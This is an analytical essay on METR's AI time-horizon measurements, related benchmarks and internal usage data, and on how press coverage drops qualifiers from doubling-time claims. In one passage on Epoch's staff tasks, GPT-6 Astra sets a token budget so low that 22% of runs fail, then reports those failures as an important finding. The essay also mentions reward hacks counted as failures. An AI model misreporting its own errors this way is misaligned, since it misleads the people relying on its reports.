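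Kwa and colleagues tested for the effect within their own suite by rating every task of a minute or longer on 16 "messiness factors" and comparing the messier half with the cleaner half. No model passed more than 30% of the messier half, which Witkin thinks should have been the headline result. This is a fair warning about the level of capability, at least for the models of early 2025. But a success rate isn't a time horizon, and if messier tasks also take longer, models would fail more of them anyway. Kwa and colleagues found no sign that models were improving more slowly on the messier half. However, the comparison covers only mild messiness, because a program can score even the messiest task in the suite.

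In later work, METR had people judge the agents' results as a whole and reports that performance dropped substantially compared with automatic scoring. A program that checks only whether code runs will pass a repair that a reviewer would reject, for example because nobody else could maintain it.

OpenAI found that on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance software jobs, the price of a job did not predict whether a model would succeed. Price should roughly follow the hours a job takes, so longer jobs apparently weren't harder for the models. METR's author still doesn't know why. A time horizon has no clear meaning for any kind of work where success doesn't fall with length.

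### Growth in other fields

METR's cross-domain study of 2025 applied the time horizon method to other fields and found similar exponential trends, though the horizons themselves differed widely. Horizons in maths were close to those in software. Horizons for computer use that depends on reading a screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those in software, partly because the models' vision is poor. The gap is similar for one physical task, making coffee in the real world, where the limitations post puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon at about two minutes, roughly a sixtieth of its 122 minutes on TH1.

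If horizons in two fields grow at the same rate, the field with the shorter horizon trails the other by a fixed time. A factor of 40 to 100 is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, so computer use would be about two years behind software at four months per doubling, and three to four years behind at seven months. A reader commenting on Witkin's article recalled that some critics had expected the exponential trend not to extend beyond software engineering, and argued that METR's study had probably proved them wrong. That seems right for the fields in the study, except for Tesla's self-driving system, which improved more slowly. But evaluators can only calculate a horizon where they can score attempts as successes or failures, so the study could not show whether the trend holds for work without a clear measure of success.

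The UK AI Security Institute's cyber tasks have the fastest growth. The table compares them with METR's software tasks.

| Tasks | Models | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| METR, software (TH1.1) | since 2023 | 131 days (107–161) |
| METR, software (TH1.1) | since 2024 | 89 days |
| AISI, cyber, 2.5 million tokens | past year | 67–91 days |
| AISI, cyber, 50 million tokens | past year | 40–50 days |

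The range in the first row is a 95% confidence interval, and the AISI ranges are the ones The Decoder reported. Cyber horizons seem to be growing faster than software horizons, but the two trends differ in more than subject. AISI's trend covers a shorter and more recent period, and growth on METR's tasks also looks faster when the trend line starts later. AISI measures 80% horizons, while these METR figures are for 50% horizons. The last two rows show that the token budget also matters. Hacking is also about as easy to train for as anything in METR's suite, because a break-in clearly succeeds or fails.

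*WeirdML Time Horizons* calculates horizons from another set of tasks. For human times, it uses a language model's estimates of how long a median AI researcher would need without AI help. METR timed professional contractors and let them use AI assistance on the RE-Bench problems, which would shorten the human times and so the horizons. The two sets of horizons are therefore not comparable in minutes. A single curve fits the WeirdML results well from June 2023 to February 2026, which agrees with Epoch AI's finding that progress on WeirdML did not speed up when reasoning models arrived.

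Progress can be quick outside software too. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that within six months the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at base difficulty. However, each run is clearly won or lost, so this is further evidence about work that a program can score.

### What the Epoch Capabilities Index can show about speed

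The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) covers far more tests than METR's suite. In the usual form of an item response model, the expected score of a model on a benchmark is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Only the difference between C and D matters. Epoch could add 50 to every C and D without changing a single prediction, or double them all and halve every a. The zero point and the size of a unit are therefore conventions, as they are for temperature in Celsius. A score of 166 is not 2.5% more capable than one of 162, and no doubling time follows from the scores.

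Comparing speeds can still make sense. If the best score rises by 10 points in one year and 20 in the next, doubling every score makes the rises 20 and 40, and growth in the second year is still twice as fast. A conversion that stretches the upper part of the scale more than the lower part would change that ratio, and only the assumed shape of the curve rules out such a conversion. METR's estimate of the speedup at Anthropic depended heavily on assumptions of this kind.

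Linear growth in ECI is also compatible with exponential growth in time horizons. If every five-point rise in ECI corresponded to one doubling of the time horizon, a steady rise in ECI would mean that the horizon doubled at regular intervals.

A single score can hide differences between subjects, and the model with the higher overall score may not lead in all of them. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Jaeho Lee reports that Astra scored 166 overall, 170 in maths and 164 in software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 scored lower overall, at 164, but higher in software engineering, at 167.

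Epoch's scores can also change after publication. Mantell and Stewart give Fable 5.1 a score of 166 instead of 164. Since the method estimates all models and benchmarks together, new results can shift the scores of old models. A two-point shift is half the gap between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol in Lee's comparison. The benchmarks also vary in quality. Mantell and Stewart report that Epoch's latest reviews rated one benchmark as verified and three as flawed, while four others had too little information for a verdict.

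### Tasks that need judgement

METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, includes tasks that a program can't grade well. According to Newsroom America, which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its researchers scored the designs and found none of them useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR chose these tasks because research involves similar decisions, such as which direction to pursue, and because reinforcement learning is hard to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm.

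The strength of a zero result depends on the number of attempts. Zero successes in ten independent designs would be compatible with a true success rate of up to 31%, and zero in a hundred with a rate of up to about 4%. A growth rate also cannot be calculated from a test on which every model scores zero, because models might be improving quickly and still be below the standard. Similarly, a strong model can improve without any change in its score on an easy test. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative evaluations and was not surprised by the results, but said a fuller understanding needs much more work.

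Epoch AI tests models on its own work and gives partial credit, so scores can improve even when the work still falls short of the standard. For the October round, described in *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models 11 tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research. They graded the results with the rubrics they would use for an employee. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the rubric items on average.

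Hong and colleagues still count 65% as failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised all of those tasks if a person had submitted them. The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended work. In a pilot experiment, Astra set the token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style and still produced a cluttered chart. Hong repeated the test in November with newer models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and again none met the standard for employees.

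The two rounds are too close together to give a growth rate. An earlier attempt doesn't help much either, because it used different tasks. In February, the Epoch researcher Anson Ho tried to automate his own job, and the AI failed every task. Epoch has also removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. Removing tasks that AI can do keeps the test difficult, but makes progress look slower unless readers count the removed tasks.

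Partial credit and pass rates can give very different impressions of how fast models improve. Suppose a task has ten rubric items and a model meets each one independently. Raising its success rate per item from 65% to 90% would raise its chance of meeting all ten from 1.3% to 35%. A model could therefore improve steadily for a long time before anyone could hand it a whole task, and then become useful quite suddenly. Real rubric items vary in difficulty, and Hong and colleagues warn that models may be meeting the easy ones first, so the remaining 35% of items could take much longer than this example suggests.

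### Horizons inside OpenAI and Google

Naam argues that real use of AI inside companies contradicts both the charts based on METR's horizons and the forecasts that rely on them. He compares horizons converted from ECI scores with the companies' own horizons, all at 80% success. For matched models, the converted horizon is 33 times as long as OpenAI's own and 41 times as long as Google's. The best ECI score on 1 September converts to 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's horizon and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam adds that OpenAI's horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predict.

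Google's figures come from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how the company gathered its first data. An AI classifier examined tasks that researchers had given to coding agents and judged whether the agents had succeeded. OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. It excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes and data points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

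These choices bias the results in both directions. Uncertain outcomes are probably more common in open-ended work, so leaving them out makes the agents look better. Counting only tasks completed without human intervention makes the agents look worse, because a researcher may step in just to save time. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one intervention. Researchers have also begun to give agents longer and higher-level work. If the tasks within each time band are now harder than they were in the spring, OpenAI's success rates understate the agents' progress.

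In November, OpenAI published newer data in a second report with the same main title. The success rates in the table's first two rows come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) and count only tasks completed without human intervention. The last two rows are rough estimates, made by drawing METR's logistic curve through those rates, with each rate placed at the geometric midpoint of its time band.

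| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Estimated 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Estimated 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% horizon for October is close to the 12 minutes implied by Naam's ratios, and it had hardly grown since March. But the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, a doubling time of about five months, or anywhere from four to six given the rounding in the published percentages. The 80% figures are much less reliable, because they extrapolate from tasks of over two hours down to a quarter of an hour. With rounding alone, the true change could be anything from a slight fall to a doubling. Naam is right that horizons inside OpenAI are short. On these figures, his claim that they are growing far more slowly than the benchmark trend holds at 80% success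 but not at 50%.

### Three objections to the comparison

Naam lists three objections to his argument, one of which is that ECI may be the wrong measure to convert from. If each doubling of the horizon corresponded to five ECI points, a factor of 33 would correspond to an error of about 25 points. Astra's scores in maths and software engineering are only six points apart, so a poor mix of benchmarks could hardly explain the whole gap. The conversion itself is more doubtful. On METR's curves, the 80% horizon is at most a fifth of the 50% horizon, so an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours implies a 50% horizon of at least 130 hours. METR considers its own measurements unreliable above 16 hours, so nobody has checked the conversion near that length.

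Comparing the estimates directly avoids the conversion. In June, METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 11.3 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, counting reward hacks as failures. That is about five times the October estimate for work inside OpenAI, rather than 33 times. METR did not consider its figure for Sol robust, and OpenAI's researchers probably had better models by October, so the true gap may be wider. But METR's human times are for people new to the code, who took 5 to 18 times as long as its own engineers on a small set of repairs. If OpenAI's estimates are for researchers who know the code, that difference could explain all of a fivefold gap and much of a larger one.

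Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Such a lead can't explain the ratios of 33 and 41, because both ratios compare the same models in two settings. It could help explain why the ratios are about four times as large when Naam uses the best model available on 1 September. Among public models, any lead was small in October, when Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared the top ECI score. Anthropic's unreleased models might be further ahead, but METR could not publish most of the evidence it found most informative about the company's progress. Naam reasonably asks Anthropic to release the kind of usage data that OpenAI has.

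The third objection, that some real tasks are impossible, is the strongest. A researcher may ask an agent to fix a fault that lies in someone else's system, or to make an idea work that never could, but METR removes or repairs faulty tasks when it finds them. If 15% of real tasks are impossible for anyone, an agent must succeed on 94% of the possible ones to succeed on 80% of all tasks. With the October curve's slope of about 0.66, the agent's 80% horizon for all tasks is then an eighth of its 80% horizon for possible tasks, while its 50% horizon falls by only about 40%. If 20% of tasks are impossible, no agent can have an 80% horizon, however capable it becomes.

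Impossible tasks could explain both why the gap is so large at 80% and why the 80% horizon inside OpenAI has barely moved. Errors in the estimated human times would have a similar effect, since they flatten the curve. Under either explanation, the low success rates still matter to someone deciding what to delegate, because an agent that can't recognise an impossible task wastes the researcher's time.

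Lack of computing power is a less likely explanation. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that some researchers use as much as $23,000 of it a day on coding agents. However, success rates depend heavily on the kind of work. EconoTimes gives 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing inference and serving code, which runs finished models for users. A company could raise or lower its overall success rate just by giving its agents a different mix of these jobs.

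### Where the measures agree

METR's software tasks, most of the other fields in its cross-domain study and the 50% horizons inside OpenAI all show exponential growth, with doubling times of a few months. AISI's cyber tasks also show exponential growth, but with shorter doubling times. Even with the smaller token budget, AISI's range is entirely below METR's interval for models since 2023. ECI supports a speed-up after reasoning models appeared, but WeirdML does not. The judgement tasks and Epoch's staff work do not yet give a usable growth rate.

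METR's messier tasks, its holistic scoring, Epoch's staff work and the usage data from OpenAI and Google all show a lower level of capability in realistic or open-ended work than on clean benchmark tasks. Estimates of the gap differ. For research inside OpenAI, they range from about 5 times to 33 times, depending on the success rate and on whether the benchmark horizon comes from METR's tests or from ECI.

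## How news reports turn an estimate into one doubling claim

To interpret a doubling time, a reader needs to know what kind of tasks it covers, how their length is measured, what success rate it assumes, which models the trend line includes, how wide the interval is, and which version of the task suite METR used. A full statement of one METR result from January 2026 might be that, on the TH1.1 suite of mainly software tasks, the human working time of the tasks that the best models complete half the time doubled every 131 days among models released since 2023, with a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days. Shortening this to "AI doubles every four months" omits all six details.

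News reports that leave out the kind of task, the human time or the success rate mostly distort how capable a model appears. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes under TH1, but its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes. A reader who takes the first figure as the length of task the model can complete reliably overestimates that length by a factor of about eleven.

News reports misrepresent the growth rate when they leave out the period, the interval or the task suite. In METR's January 2026 post on limitations, Thomas Kwa writes that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since the original paper, or one doubling every three and a half months. He also gives the long-run trend as one doubling every six to seven months. Both rates are correct for their periods, but a journalist could quote either one as "METR's doubling time".

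### Which qualifiers survive

METR (2025) announced the original result in a social media thread on 19 March 2025. In the first post, METR gave the doubling time as about seven months and called the result a kind of "Moore's Law for AI agents", a year before the New York Times made the same comparison. The AI Digest project also used the phrase in the title of its explainer, *A new Moore's Law for AI agents*.

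The table compares METR's first post with six later accounts. The New York Times profiled METR in April 2026, and The Star reprinted the profile as *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026). Lee wrote about the chart in a newsletter the same month. Two accounts come from small technology sites, AI Productivity's *AI Forecaster Ajeya Cotra Says Agent Capabilities Are Doubling Every 3.5 Months* and Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026). The last is Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article from November.

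This set is hand-picked, so it can't show how common each omission is in the press. "Yes" means the qualifier appears in or near the passage with the growth figure.

| Account | Doubling time given | Software | Human time | 50% success | Period | Suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, first post | 7 months | No | No | No | No | Only one existed |
| AI Digest | 7 months, recently 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Number of tasks only |
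| AI Productivity | 212 days, recently 3.5 months | Partly | No | No | Partly | No |
| The Star (New York Times) | 7 months, recently 3 to 4 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Lee | 6 to 7 months | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | No |
| Newsroom America (on MIT Technology Review) | 4 months | Partly | Yes | No | No | Old and new |
| Faisal | 4 months, now 3.6 | Partly | Yes | No | No | Old and new |

The table has no interval column because none of these passages gives an interval for the doubling time, though Lee gives one for a single model's horizon.

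News reports mention human time most often, perhaps because the figure is hard to explain without it. Only AI Digest's explainer gives the success rate. The New York Times article replaces the 50% rate with the word "reliably", which few people would use for something that fails half the time. The article does report that the tasks are limited to programming and AI research, that the chart doesn't measure how many jobs AI could displace, and that Nathan Witkin considers the evaluation close to useless. It also gives a range for METR researchers' guesses about whether an "intelligence explosion" would start in 2026, from less than 1% to around 10%, but gives no range for the doubling time beyond "three to four months".

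The article also seems to date the acceleration too late. It places the sharp upward turn at models like Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which came out in late 2025. But people were already citing a four-month doubling time in July 2025, and AI Digest applies that figure to all of 2024 and 2025. A reader would think that growth had sped up only a few months before the article appeared, although the evidence for a change goes back to 2024.

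The article also describes Moore's law as a doubling every year that held for more than 50 years, omitting that Gordon Moore lengthened the period to two years in 1975.

The headlines leave out more than the articles do. The *AI Productivity* headline attributes the 3.5-month rate to Ajeya Cotra and applies it to "agent capabilities". Cotra had written about software tasks, and she said in the same post that she didn't take the newest horizon literally. Faisal's headline refers to AI finishing "a Week's Worth of Human Work", but an AI with a horizon of one working week is still far from able to do an employee's job for a week.

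### The 14.5-hour figure

METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart on 20 February 2026. The first estimate was about 14.5 hours, with a 95% interval from 6 to 98 hours. On 3 March METR fixed the regularization mistake, which lowered the estimate to about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The old figure was current for 11 days but has stayed in circulation much longer.

Aigazine, a small technology site, reported 14.5 hours as a record and included the interval, but wrongly explained it as a sign of how much sustained AI work varies with task complexity. The interval describes METR's uncertainty about a single number, and adding more hard tasks would narrow it even if the model stayed the same.

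AI Digest's explainer gives "over fourteen hours" with no interval. The page is labelled "last updated March 2026" and still had the uncorrected figure in December. Further down, it extrapolates the seven-month trend and predicts that AI will reach tasks of one working day, eight hours, in 2027, although the opening figure, measured in 2026, is already higher than that. Somebody had evidently updated the top of the page but not the forecast.

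Cotra used the corrected estimate and its interval two days after the correction. Lee did the same in April and told readers that they have to hover over the model's dot on METR's page to see the interval. But even Joel Becker of METR was still quoting the old estimate of roughly 14.5 hours when Lee interviewed him.

The correction was small compared with the uncertainty, since each estimate lies well inside the other's interval. Missing it mattered little to readers who had seen the original estimate of 14.5 hours with its range of 6 to 98 hours, but those who had seen only "14.5 hours" had no reason to expect the figure to change.

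The interval matters even more to anyone who turns the record into a growth rate. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes under TH1.1 before the correction, and Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months later with 14.5 hours. That is a doubling every 1.7 months. With the limits of the first interval in place of 14.5 hours, and treating the older model's figure as exact, the doubling time could be anywhere from 18 days to more than 14 months, so these two models alone can't support a responsible headline about the speed of progress.

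Short-term comparisons are especially tempting because companies compete over them. The New York Times reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have fought to outdo each other's time horizons. Short-term comparisons on other indexes are uncertain too. Claude Fable 5 set a record on the Epoch Capabilities Index with a score of 161, one point above the previous leader, but its 90% interval was 156 to 169, which implies a standard error of about four points. If the previous leader's score was equally uncertain and the two errors were independent, the chance that Fable 5 was really ahead would be about 57%.

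The true chance could be higher, since Epoch AI estimates all the scores together and they share some of their error. A paired comparison would help settle the question. But "the most capable model yet" is a strong conclusion to draw from a one-point lead on an index whose published scores can later shift by two points.

### Four months or seven?

MIT Technology Review published an article about the chart, *This is the most misunderstood graph in AI*, on 5 February 2026. It reported that Opus 4.5's horizon could be anywhere from about two hours to 20 hours. In it, Kwa said he expected the hype machine to "strip out all the caveats" whatever METR did. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) recommends the article as a "particularly nuanced" account of what a time horizon is and how people misunderstand it.

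The magazine returned to the subject in November, when METR released its harder tasks. According to Newsroom America, the magazine's main question was how far progress on automatically checkable tasks carries over to work where success is harder to measure. It also noted, as a headline about doubling would not, that people disagree about why OpenAI's models do worse on its employees' tasks than on METR's original ones.

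According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), the magazine said that "the original plot" showed a doubling every four months, and Faisal gives the same rate for the original chart. This rate initially looks wrong because METR first published the chart with a doubling time of seven months.

The word "original" may explain the four-month figure, because METR added models to the plot one at a time from March 2025 until May 2026, as Nguyen and Fithian point out. If "original" means the chart as it stood before the November update, four months is close to METR's doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023. If it means the chart as first published, the figure is wrong. A date or suite version would have removed the ambiguity.

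The difference affects how readers interpret the November update's doubling time of about 3.6 months. Compared with four months, it looks like steady growth with perhaps a slight acceleration, while compared with seven, it looks as if growth has nearly doubled in speed. The second comparison would make a far more dramatic story, but neither is sound because the figures come from different tasks and different periods.

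Accounts of the judgement tasks in the same update also left out information, in this case making AI look worse. According to a summary of Faisal's article, no model "cleared the bar" on judgement-heavy work. Yet Newsroom America reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The summary omits this tentative sign of improvement. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

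### "AI slows developers by 19%"

Reports have also dropped the qualifiers from another METR result, this time in the sceptics' favour. In 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who worked on 246 tasks in projects they already knew well. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI tools. With AI allowed, tasks took 19% longer on average, with a 95% interval of 2% to 39% longer. The developers believed the tools had made them about 20% faster.

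"AI slows developers by 19%" leaves out who the developers were, how well they knew the code, which tools they had, and that the true slowdown could have been as small as 2%. The New York Times reports that sceptics took the study behind this claim as proof that the AI coding revolution was mostly hype. A trial of 16 experts using early-2025 tools on their own projects can't establish that. It is much better evidence against relying on developers' impressions of how much time they save, because the participants thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

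The trial and the time horizon chart can both be right, though many readers thought they contradicted each other. METR's human times are for people new to the code, while the developers in the trial knew theirs well. On its own repairs, METR found that newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as insiders, so a job that takes a newcomer an hour would take an insider between 3 and 12 minutes. An AI model that succeeds at the job half the time may save the newcomer a lot of time, but the insider can easily spend longer writing the request and checking the answer than doing the work.

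METR published a follow-up in February 2026. The New York Times reports its result as a probable speedup of about 20%, which reads like a simple reversal of the first trial. In its own summary, METR is more hesitant about the number but concludes more confidently that newer models speed developers up materially. It also concludes that this kind of trial has become unreliable. Some developers refused to take part, or withheld certain tasks, because they expected AI to speed up that work and didn't want to do it without AI.

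Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that each take an hour, and AI halves the time for 40 of them but makes no difference to the rest. Using AI for everything saves 20 hours out of 100, or 20%. If the developer keeps 20 of those 40 tasks out of the trial, the remaining 80 tasks take 70 hours with AI instead of 80, and the measured saving is 12.5%. This is why METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger than the raw data show.

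Many developers now run several AI agents at once. If three tasks each take an hour but overlap completely, the developer finishes all three in one hour, and a trial that records the time spent on each task would miss most of the gain. The claim "AI speeds developers up by 20%" would therefore leave out as much context as the claim it replaces, and the figure may be too low.

### Where the qualifiers get lost

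Some qualifiers disappear before a journalist is involved. The title of Kwa and colleagues' paper refers to "long tasks" without mentioning software, and METR's first post applied the trend to "tasks that AIs can do". The third post in the thread specified software tasks and human completion times, and the next two explained the 50% success rate. But people share single posts, and the first post, which was the most likely to be shared, had none of these qualifiers.

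*The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus's critical commentary on the paper and its reception, blames social media posts for the "unwarranted leap" of applying the findings to tasks in general, which it acknowledges the paper doesn't do. None of the posts it examined considered that a trend in software might not hold elsewhere. The commentary is fair to the paper but a little generous to METR, whose own opening post invited the same reading. METR's later study found similar growth rates in several other fields, so the leap was less wrong about the growth rate than about the level.

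The number can change as people pass it on. In July 2025, an account called AISafetyMemes reported the seven-month doubling, said that growth was speeding up, and asked readers to imagine the implications of "doubling every 4 MONTHS". Orban (2025) quoted the post and wrote that METR now reported a fall in the doubling time from seven months to four, which he took as confirmation of his hypothesis that AI is growing faster than exponentially. A faster rate in recent models fits that hypothesis, but it doesn't confirm it, because it also fits a single change of pace around 2024 followed by ordinary exponential growth.

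METR's chart also cut off the top of Opus 4.6's interval, as *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a critique from April 2026, points out. The interval's upper limit, 66 hours, is 5.5 times the estimate, while its lower limit, 5.3 hours, is less than half of it. On the chart's logarithmic scale, the upper part of the interval should therefore be about twice as long as the lower part. With the top missing, the chart didn't show how much better the model might be than the trend implied. The critique rightly calls this misleading, although readers could see the full limits by hovering over the dot.

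Another complaint in the critique is that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, though the newer model was obviously better. This overlap on the chart makes METR's evidence look weaker than it is. LawrenceC, a METR staff member, replied that differences between models are generally significant despite the overlap, because the models attempt the same tasks. He agreed that METR probably needs a better way to present the uncertainty. An arrow where a bar leaves the chart would show that the interval continues, and an interval for the ratio between two models' horizons would show the uncertainty in their difference.

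In November, OpenAI drew attention to its models' weaker results on its employees' own work, even though companies have a motive to drop caveats from a flattering chart. One statement is not enough to judge how companies usually present such figures.

News reports then drop some of the remaining qualifiers, for example by changing 50% success to "reliably". More can be lost when one outlet summarizes another's reporting, so the magazine's article may well have included qualifiers that are missing from Newsroom America's version. The summary also gives METR's estimate for Anthropic only as "a factor of two", without its range of 1.3 to 3 times.

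METR has worked hard to keep news reports from turning its estimates into one doubling claim. It corrects common misreadings one by one on its time horizons page, and it puts the warning about measurements above 16 hours on the chart itself. When Opus 4.6 came out, David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The title of the November update by Kinniment and colleagues limits the claim to capabilities relevant to AI research.

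In the November coverage, Newsroom America and Faisal both put the models' weakness on judgement tasks in their headlines, next to the growth. METR had tested models on such tasks, so the limitation was itself a finding and made a good story. Neither account gives the success rate or the interval with its growth figure, and both remained details of method. Kwa's pessimism seems justified for caveats in a list of frequently asked questions, but less so for a limitation that METR can measure and report as a result.

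The simple headline is defensible. Outside reanalyses such as ErnestScribbler's have barely changed METR's estimate of the growth rate, so someone who remembers only that AI has been getting better at software quickly for years has understood the main result. "Doubling every few months" conveys that better than a sentence with many qualifiers, which most people would not finish.

The defence fails when a reader uses the doubling time to calculate growth. Over two years, a doubling every seven months multiplies the horizon by about 11, while a doubling every four months multiplies it by 64. The defence also fails when a reader drops the word "software" and applies the rate to work for which METR has no trend.

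A short summary can stay accurate for longer if it gives a range. Near the end of its launch thread, METR wrote that it was fairly confident in a rough trend of one to four doublings a year. Almost every doubling time METR has since published for its main suites falls within that range; the fastest, 89 days, is just outside it at 4.1 doublings a year. "The length of software tasks AI can do is doubling one to four times a year" is hardly longer than the headline about seven months, and it matches the later estimates much better.
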